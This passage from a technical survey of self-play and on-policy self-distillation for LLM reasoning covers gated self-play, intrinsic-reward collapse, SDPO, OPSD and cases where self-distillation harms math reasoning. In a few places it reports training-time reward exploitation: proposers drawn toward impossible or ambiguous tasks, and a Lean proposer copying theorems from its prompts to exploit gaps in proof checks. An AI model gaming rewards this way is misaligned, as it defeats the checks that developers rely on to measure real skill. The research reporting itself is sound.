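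An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. A developer watching only the average would have missed the near-total loss of the skill that the loop was training. The difference between reward and true accuracy was a much earlier warning sign, but measuring it requires correct answers for at least some training tasks.

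Pu and colleagues also tested whether a leak is safer once the model has learned something. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5%. The model did about as well as the strict run until step 400, but it scored 42.0% against the strict run's 67.4% at step 450, and 48.1% against 68.6% at step 500. This is odd, because a 5% leak from the start had hardly lowered accuracy. Runs may vary a lot, in which case the thresholds are only rough.

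With a strict gate, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old tasks, and stagnated after about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool. Moderate leaks didn't help, since they left this share about the same. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### How much the gate explains

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable, that no reward is enough without one, and that researchers should therefore work on the data more than on the reward. But the gate is an outside check that relies on Python, so even the loop with two intrinsic rewards doesn't show that self-play can do without outside information. The experiment does show that checking the questions can sometimes replace checking the answers, which is useful because checking questions often takes less work.

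The twin task also limits the claim, because grounded rewards prevented collapse there without a gate. Pu and colleagues reply that the language acts as an implicit gate, since it has no ambiguous programs. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any setting where a grounded reward works alone can be said to have an implicit gate.

The distinction between gate and reward is not sharp. If every answer to an ambiguous task earned a reward of zero, the solver would learn nothing from the task, just as if the gate had rejected it.

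The choice of proposer reward may have made the ungated runs worse. Under the paper's formula as written, a task that the solver never gets right earns the full reward of 1, which encourages the proposer to write impossible or ambiguous tasks. Absolute Zero gives such tasks no reward, and *CompassPlay* (2026) describes that restriction as part of the common difficulty reward. The restriction might have removed some of the incentive to write broken programs in the ungated runs, but none of the seven configurations included it.

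Even with a verifier, the proposer's reward affects the solver's accuracy. *CompassPlay* keeps Absolute Zero's verifier but rewards the proposer for tasks that would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems would. Over three runs of each method, this raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% in programming and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics.

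The same reward failed in a different way on Lean theorems. The reference was the proof of a theorem in the proposer's prompt, and 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near copies of the ones in its prompts by round 75. Like the unguided conjecturer in SGS, this proposer exploited a weakness that Lean's proof checks don't cover.

### Collapse on well-posed problems

The strongest evidence against the claim that a gate is enough comes from training on existing problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, including majority voting and several measures of confidence. Although they tuned each method separately, performance rose and then fell under all five, and even the most stable settings led to collapse at around 1,000 steps. The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted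 at most 700 steps, so they may have ended too early to show the same decline.

Other models and subjects show a similar pattern. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that intrinsic rewards failed during long training for every model it tested except one specialized in mathematics, and even that model collapsed when the reward was its own confidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that intrinsic rewards improved programming at first but later risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

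He and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness. In their analysis, a full update under a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer with a 60% probability rises to 80%, whether or not it is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a model chooses the right one of two answers 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of 15 only 21%.

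Strengthening each problem's majority answer doesn't explain why a model ends up answering 1 to everything, or why the number of problems matters. He and colleagues found that training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the preference on problem *i* is

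$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* belongs to that problem alone and *v* is a bias shared by all of them, such as a liking for one particular number. With *N* problems, each *u<sub>i</sub>* receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, while *v* collects the signal from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer each one stays undecided, and the more time a small shared bias has to grow. The number of problems needed for collapse is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling the strength of the shared bias cuts that number to about a quarter.

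Ding tested this in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory did no better at forecasting individual runs than always predicting collapse.

Shared errors also help explain why training on wrong labels can work for a while. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the weight updates from majority votes with those from correct answers in five models. On average, the two pointed in the same direction, because the errors on different problems were unrelated and largely canceled out. They then flipped about 20% of the correct labels. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one was about 1, meaning nearly the same direction, when they chose the labels at random, but only 0.29 when they chose them by response length.

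This could help explain what happened without the gate in *Survive or Collapse*. If the ungated tasks repeatedly rewarded the same bad habit, their errors would have added up. Pu and colleagues did not measure this, and the training runs Wilson and colleagues analyzed were short.

Changing the reward helped in several experiments, as we would expect if the reward drives collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, training remained stable when the pseudo-labels came from the original model instead of the latest one. *M-GRPO* (2025) adds votes from a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly changing average of earlier weights. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three self-rewarding methods collapsed on two sets of math problems, while a method that took its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model did not. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more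 weight in the vote to answers that pass an outside check.

Pu and colleagues think such corrections treat a symptom rather than the cause. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because its only intrinsic solver reward was simple agreement with the latest model's answers, and these methods were designed to improve on that reward. The frozen labels and *Co-rewarding* were tested only on existing problems, not with a proposer that writes broken ones.

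## SDPO: the model teaches itself after seeing feedback

When a program fails its tests, the computer running it can usually report the error type, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) to use all of this feedback. The model first answers a question. A copy of the model with the feedback in its prompt then rescores that answer token by token, and training moves the model toward the copy's probabilities.

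### On-policy distillation

SDPO adapts a method that normally requires a stronger teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text from a fixed dataset or from the teacher. When it later writes on its own, an early mistake can lead it into situations that this text never covered. If the student divides where it should have multiplied, for example, a teacher's solution without that mistake won't show how to recover from it. Song and Zheng note that in the worst case, the total error from small imitation mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error.

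In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, including after mistakes, and the student trains to match them. This can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. According to Song and Zheng, Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation of its eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and led to a higher score on AIME 2024. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to build the stronger teacher.

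A stronger teacher is often unavailable, and none exists for the best model. On-policy self-distillation therefore uses the model itself as the teacher and gives it privileged context. A model that can't write a correct program unaided may still be able to identify what is wrong with its attempt when given the error message.

### One round of SDPO

The model writes several answers to a question, and a program runs each one and returns feedback. SDPO then prompts the self-teacher with the question, a successful answer from the same group or the feedback on the failed attempt, and finally an instruction to solve the original question correctly.

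SDPO places the original answer after this prompt, and the self-teacher computes the probability of each possible next token at every position. This is much faster than having it write a new answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

Hübotter and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-8B. The question asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes:

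```python
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

The feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the correction is to delete `+ 1`. Although the feedback contained no corrected code, the self-teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the range had to change.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between student and self-teacher at every position *t*:

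$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *f* the feedback. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Both distributions come from the same weights, so without this operator, training could also reduce the loss by moving the self-teacher toward the student, which would teach the model to ignore feedback.

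To save memory, SDPO compares only the 100 tokens that the student considers most likely at each position, plus the combined probability of all the others. For stability, it also replaces the KL divergence with a symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### An advantage for every token

The KL loss leads to an update of the same form as in reinforcement learning. At one position, let π(*a*) be the student's probability for token *a* and *q*(*a*) the self-teacher's. With *q* fixed, the gradient of the divergence is

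$$\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}+\sum_a\nabla\pi(a).$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇π(*a*) equals π(*a*)∇log π(*a*), a step that lowers the loss moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,A(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a),\qquad A(a)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

*A*(*a*) serves as an advantage. It is positive if the feedback makes a token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. SPIN's log-ratio has a similar form but compares two sets of weights, while *A*(*a*) compares two prompts.

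Suppose the student gives the plus sign after `n` a probability of 0.9 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes it less likely. If the student gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.05 in that position and the self-teacher gives it 0.85, the bracket's advantage is about +2.8, and training makes it more likely even though the student never wrote it there. The function's name has an advantage of zero because both copies give it the same probability.

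If this function failed and others in the group passed, GRPO's single advantage would discourage the function's name as much as the faulty `+ 1`. For a 500-token answer, SDPO computes 101 advantages at each position, or 50,500 in total, while GRPO computes only one. When every answer in a group fails, SDPO can also learn from the error messages, which GRPO can't.

GRPO does have the benefit of computing its advantages directly from the test results. SDPO's advantages also depend on how well the model interprets the feedback, and nothing in the loss checks that interpretation. If the self-teacher misinterprets an error message, training moves the student toward the same misinterpretation.

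### Results against GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on tasks where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. SDPO showed the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question, which it could not do when every attempt failed. They trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct for five hours on undergraduate science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. Accuracy averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with an improved version of GRPO. Most of the lead came from Olmo's results in chemistry, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo.

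Models trained with SDPO also wrote answers that were, on average, less than a third as long as those from models trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong answer. The SDPO model chose the right answer in 764 tokens. In other self-distillation experiments, however, shorter reasoning has come with lower accuracy.

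The next experiment used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed tests as feedback.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v6 | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. It also beat fine-tuning on answers the self-teacher wrote, which suggests that correcting the student's own text is more useful than imitating the teacher's. Hübotter and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% on these problems. But Qwen had trained on them, with half of the tests providing the feedback, so the comparison with GRPO is more informative.

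SDPO still outperformed GRPO when the researchers averaged all of an answer's advantages into one number, so the text feedback helped even without token-level detail. Giving each position its own advantage improved accuracy, and including the alternative tokens improved it further.

Accuracy also depended on what the feedback contained. After 60 training steps, it was 39.9% when the self-teacher received only the test output, 42.6% when it received only a successful answer, and 48.3% when it received both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt reduced accuracy to 44.5%. The self-teacher then tended to stick with that attempt. Before training, 30% of the answers it wrote with the attempt in the prompt produced the same test output as the attempt, compared with 10% without it.

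SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, up to the eight-billion-parameter model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This may be because small models are poor at using feedback in a prompt. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaging the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone, but the same mixture made the largest model slightly worse.

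### A teacher that changes slowly

If the self-teacher always uses the student's latest weights, any error that the student learns becomes part of the teacher at the next step. SDPO therefore gives the self-teacher weights θ′ that follow the student's weights θ slowly:

$$\theta'\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta'+\alpha\,\theta.$$

With α = 0.01, each update moves the self-teacher 1% of the way toward the student. If the student stopped changing, the self-teacher would need about 69 updates to move halfway to the student. A second version mixes the predictions of the initial and current self-teachers instead of mixing parameters, and gives the current self-teacher's predictions a weight of 1%.

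| Self-teacher's weights | Best accuracy in 90 steps | Average accuracy over those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the student's | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Initial weights, with 1% of the current predictions mixed in | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training eventually broke down when the self-teacher used the latest weights. Freezing the self-teacher was enough to prevent this, and letting it improve slowly, through a moving average of the weights, added about a point of average accuracy. *Co-rewarding* and M-GRPO rely on the same kind of moving average.

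The student surpassed its self-teacher even when the teacher's weights were frozen. The initial self-teacher got 42.5% of answers correct when it wrote them itself, but the student it trained reached 48.8%. This is possible because the self-teacher receives new feedback on each attempt, so it can keep correcting mistakes.

### Problems the model almost never solves

SDPO can also train on a single problem until the model solves it. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO updated the model's weights after each batch of 16 attempts, using the feedback on that batch.

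Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the feedback stayed in the prompt. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of success. It also solved one problem that neither of the others did, first succeeding on attempt 321, after 20 updates. The nine problems exclude any that all three methods failed to solve, so these percentages would be lower for an unfiltered set.

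The initial self-teacher never produced a correct program for 78% of the hard problems in the wider test-time experiment. It could still help by making one known mistake less likely, and the next attempt then produced new feedback. TTSP had no feedback from the target problem, and it brought almost no improvement on problems this hard.

### OPSD: a reference solution instead of feedback

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for math problems that come with solutions. Its method, OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), puts the reference solution in the self-teacher's prompt before the student's answer. For example, if the student has to find the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2, the self-teacher also receives a solution that finds 6*x* + 2 and then 14, with an instruction to understand it and solve the problem in its own way. As in SDPO, the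 self-teacher only scores the student's text.

OPSD freezes the self-teacher at the initial weights and uses forward KL. In a test on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, while reverse KL raised it only to 37.5%.

The researchers also found that connecting words often contributed more to the divergence than numbers and mathematical terms did, so the model was partly learning style. They capped the contribution of each vocabulary entry at each position, which prevented accuracy from collapsing in a test with the smallest model.

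| Average on three math contests | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best result in 500 steps | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best result in 100 steps | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD generated one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000, so GRPO could use about 125 times as many tokens. The two methods were closer in accuracy, with OPSD's best results above GRPO's for all three models, but choosing the best result after testing inflates both methods' scores. After 100 steps, OPSD scored slightly below GRPO's best for the two larger models.

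The smallest model gained the most, the opposite of the pattern in SDPO. A worked solution may be easier for a small model to use than an error message, and the larger models also started with higher scores.

A more powerful model had written the reference solutions, so OPSD takes the stronger teacher out of the training loop but keeps its solutions in the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered all three averages. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the solutions' concise style, since the fine-tuned models reasoned for less time on the tests. OPSD improved the models' scores with these solutions because the student didn't have to copy them.

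### A signal that fades along the answer

Training Qwen3-1.7B with OPSD on 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 1,024 did not reliably improve results. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, based on experiments in which the self-teacher has a source document and the student must learn to answer questions without it.

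Suppose the document names the head of a company's marketing team, and the student begins a general description of what marketing teams do. At the first generic word, the self-teacher assigns a much higher probability to naming the person. A few words later, more generic text is the most likely continuation, even for the self-teacher, which has the document. On a set of chemistry questions, the divergence between self-teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of an answer as in the last quarter.

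Their method, speculative self-distillation, lets the student write until its next-token distribution differs from the self-teacher's by more than a set threshold. The self-teacher then chooses the next token, and the student continues from there. Training still compares the two distributions at every position. Across three question-answering tasks, accuracy was at most 1.4 points below that of fully on-policy training and sometimes slightly above it, with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens.

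### Which components help: UniSD

SDPO and OPSD differ in their feedback, their teachers' weights and their loss functions, so we can't tell from their scores which of these choices matter. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five additions to on-policy self-distillation, using the same data and training settings for each. In all five, the self-teacher's prompt contains a demonstration, such as the right answer with an explanation.

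| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9 |
| OPSD | 68.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.3 |
| SDFT, with an expert demonstration for the self-teacher | 70.1 |
| GKD, an earlier on-policy distillation method | 70.5 |
| Capping large differences at single tokens | 70.3 |
| Contrast with a self-teacher that has a wrong answer in its prompt | 71.9 |
| Matching the self-teacher's internal activations as well as its probabilities | 72.1 |
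| Moving-average self-teacher | 72.5 |
| Giving less weight to answers on which several self-teachers disagree | 72.5 |
| All five additions | 73.3 |

The tests cover science, common sense, programming and tool use. The four most effective additions are within 0.6 points, so their order is uncertain. A moving-average self-teacher alone provided most of the improvement, and training with it took an estimated 0.10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, compared with 0.26 for the full combination. The benefit of a moving-average self-teacher agrees with SDPO's results, although Song and Zheng cite another method for which a frozen self-teacher worked better.

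Agreement was the most useful part of the combination. Removing it reduced accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the moving average and about one point each for the contrast and the matched activations. To measure agreement, Jin and colleagues put a different solved example in each of several self-teachers' prompts and had them all score the same student answer. In the version that works token by token, each token's weight is

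$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+\gamma\,\delta_t},$$

where δ<sub>*t*</sub> measures how much the self-teachers' scores vary and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, a token with a disagreement of 1 counts half as much as one on which the self-teachers agree.

Unlike in R-Zero, agreement here only changes how much the model learns from a correction, so a mistaken consensus probably does less harm. Agreement is still a weak guide to correctness. When the self-teachers were given one right and one wrong answer to a science question, they disagreed more about the wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

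Errors in the demonstrations did little damage. When the researchers corrupted 5% to 20% of them, the full method's accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the original. Supervised fine-tuning lost 5.2 points when its training answers contained the errors. It trains the model to reproduce errors in the data, whereas a self-teacher can partly disregard a bad demonstration.

### Use in released models

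Developers of released models have adopted both kinds of on-policy distillation. According to Song and Zheng, DeepSeek's 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4 describes on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models into one student, which matches their probabilities over the whole vocabulary. These teachers are separate models whose advantage comes from specialized training rather than extra information in a prompt.

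Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a method much closer to SDPO in its account of Composer 2.5, a 2026 model for programming agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company started from Kimi 2.5's open weights and trained the model further on code before using reinforcement learning. In a long programming session, a single reward at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong. Cursor therefore picks out a particular message, such as one with a bad tool call or a confusing explanation, and inserts a short hint about it into the context at that point. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint could list the available tools.

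The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities for that message toward the teacher's. SDPO rescores a whole answer, while Cursor's hints target a single step. Cursor also keeps the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, which rewards the model for the result of the whole task. This should limit the damage from a misleading hint.

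## When the self-teacher makes the model worse

A model rarely writes "wait" or "let me check" when its prompt contains a worked solution. A student that learns to match that model's probabilities stops writing such things too, although it won't have a solution to rely on for new problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why self-distillation can harm mathematical reasoning.

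Several models trained with SDPO on 14,000 competition problems gave shorter answers, as in SDPO's original experiments, but became less accurate. The self-teacher had a correct solution in its prompt, and its weights were frozen. On AIME 2024, which was not part of the training data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from about 55% to about 32%, a relative drop of 40.7%. The relative drops were 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Olmo3-7B-Instruct also ended below its starting point. GRPO, trained on the same problems, raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, to 56%.

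### How a solution removes doubt

Kim and colleagues measured doubt by counting how often ten words appeared, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". They chose 100 problems that the DeepSeek model solved only some of the time and had it answer them with different amounts of help in its prompt.

| What the prompt adds to the problem | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
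|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

As the prompt revealed more, the model's answers became shorter and expressed less doubt. Doubt words fell from 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 5, so the shorter answers don't fully explain the drop. During self-distillation, the student's and self-teacher's predictions also differed unusually strongly on these words, with a KL divergence up to 6.8 times the average where the student wrote "Hmm".

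On one AIME problem, the SDPO model gave a wrong answer that another check could have caught. The problem asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The digits in each column must therefore add up to 9, and those in the top row to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The SDPO model derived both conditions but left out the second when it counted, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It tested its reasoning on the example in the question, but that example meets both conditions, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. A grid with 000 above 999 would have revealed it, because its columns add up to only 27. The GRPO model answered 45 and then tested several grids of its own.

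### Does the loss of doubt cause the damage?

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and separately on 800 it had written with the full solution in its prompt. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, but to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. Training on correct answers can therefore seriously harm a model. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't establish whether the model got worse because they expressed less doubt or because they were shorter.

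In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model with GRPO but gave every doubt word an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This is better evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the damage, although the penalty also applied to words such as "check" when they expressed no doubt.

Prompting the self-teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. With the solution in its prompt, the model used 31.4 doubt words per answer, up from 8.8 but far below the 182.5 it used without the solution. The student's score still fell substantially.

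### When shorter answers are good enough

Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO made answers both shorter and more accurate, and they describe much of the "hmm" and "wait" in GRPO's answers as superficial. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the range of tasks. The chemistry dataset in the SDPO experiments has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test uses the same types. The programming experiment tested the model on its training problems. A model can answer familiar questions without much exploration, so it loses little by becoming more direct.

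To test this, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 math problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored below GRPO even on the training problems. On unfamiliar problems, the damage was worst with the smallest training sets, and SDPO remained below the original model even with the full dataset. Training on a narrow set of tasks therefore still causes the damage, but tests on similar tasks don't reveal it.

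The limit on answer length also matters. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports training five models that reason at length before answering, all of which got worse. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8% on three math contests. With answers limited to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. They did worse at around 32,000 tokens, where the originals could use the extra length to explore and correct themselves.

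The training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which might have taught the models to stop early. Kaur and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt had no solution, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included one. The limit therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it a full solution.

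Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode for long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this mode either on or off, then tested it with the mode on. Its average score was 59.1% before training, 59.0% after training with thinking off, and 53.2% after training with thinking on. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with losses of 8.3 to 10.8 points on the same three contests when thinking was on.

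This helps explain why OPSD improved the same family of models. Its student trained with thinking off and its self-teacher had thinking on, so the student could learn some habits of longer reasoning. When Kim and colleagues tried this combination with Qwen3-1.7B, the score rose at first and later declined. When both the student and the teacher had thinking on, the score fell throughout.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

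Expressing less doubt may not be the only reason students get worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that students also learn to refer to the self-teacher's solution, which they never see, with phrases such as "the example solution uses". After OPSD training with thinking on, Qwen3-4B did this in 66.7% of its answers, up from 13.6%. Its average score on three contests fell from 59.4% to 52.5%, but its rate of doubt words barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, found a lower rate after training.

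Chen and colleagues corrected the self-teacher by changing its activations. They calculated the average difference between its activations in passages that cite a solution and in passages that don't, and subtracted a multiple of this difference while the self-teacher scored the student's answers. They also added a direction associated with reconsidering a step to the activations. The student trained this way reached 61.1% and cited a solution in 13.1% of its answers. For Qwen3-8B and an Olmo model, the results were within a point of the untrained scores, so the correction removed the harm but training added little beyond that.

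### What to put in the self-teacher's prompt

A reference solution can also discourage correct steps simply because it words them differently. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of privileged context for a Qwen3-1.7B student: a reference solution, and a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones.

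With the reference solution, nearly every token in a fully correct answer could receive a negative advantage, because the reference took a different route or used different notation. With the critique, correct steps had positive advantages, and the strongly negative ones clustered around the error. The critique had to copy the correct steps, because the negative advantages returned when it only stated that a step was correct.

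The student reached 35.83% accuracy with the critique, 30.56% with the reference solution and 19.72% with GRPO. These results come from one small student and 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint for each method by its test score. The student also had help from a stronger model, because the critic was QwQ-32B, which is much larger and had the reference solution in its prompt.

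A prompt can instead reveal less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution with short hints that another model had prepared in advance. These included the problem's category, a strategy, and a framing, which describes the problem without choosing a method. For the grid problem, the category might be counting arrangements of digits, and the strategy might be to write an equation for each sum.

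| Self-teacher's privileged context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

These are averages of the best scores on three contests. For the two larger models, every hint beat the full solution, although the category hints averaged 18 tokens and the solutions 657. The smallest model did best with the solution, perhaps because it couldn't work out the steps from a hint. When Tian and colleagues repeated the framing and category runs with three random seeds, the larger models' mean gains over the full solution in this average were all below one point. The two larger models backtracked less with hints than with full solutions, so a return of doubt doesn't explain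 their gains.

### The solution or the effect of the prompt?

The solution given to the self-teacher might not need to match the problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher a solution to a different problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 55.8% with this setup, and to 45.0% when the self-teacher had the matching solution. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, with thinking off for both copies.

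| Self-teacher's extra context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other math problems | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| One algebra solution, used throughout | 35.8% | 31.9% |
| The same algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
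| Final answer to the same problem | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% |

An incorrect solution to an unrelated problem can't show the student how to solve the current one, so much of the gain must come from how a substantial mathematical example changes the self-teacher's style of reasoning. Here, the example may add little more than a demonstration of how to write a good solution, which brings out abilities the model already has.

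The last row is a reason to read the whole table with caution. A self-teacher with the student's initial weights and no extra information should have almost nothing to teach, yet training against it nearly destroyed the model. Something else in the setup, such as the wording of the prompt, must have had a large effect. Each result also comes from a single training run. For Qwen3-1.7B, the self-teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off. Training helped that model even without extra context, so thinking mode alone accounts for part of its gain.

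### A teacher that follows its student

A frozen self-teacher limits how far its bias can shift the student. Suppose the student writes "wait" at some point with a probability of 20%, and a solution in the self-teacher's prompt divides the odds by four. A student that matches this self-teacher ends up at 5.9%. If the self-teacher then takes on the student's weights and the solution has the same effect, the bias compounds. The next target is 1.5%, and after another round of matching and copying, it is 0.4%.

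When Kim and colleagues let the self-teacher move 5% of the way toward the student at each update, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a frozen self-teacher. Hübotter and colleagues had found a slight advantage for a moving self-teacher, but their self-teacher moved only 1% of the way, and they tested it on programming.

Update speed may explain much of this disagreement. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 training runs with two models, five tasks and five update rates (0, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25%).

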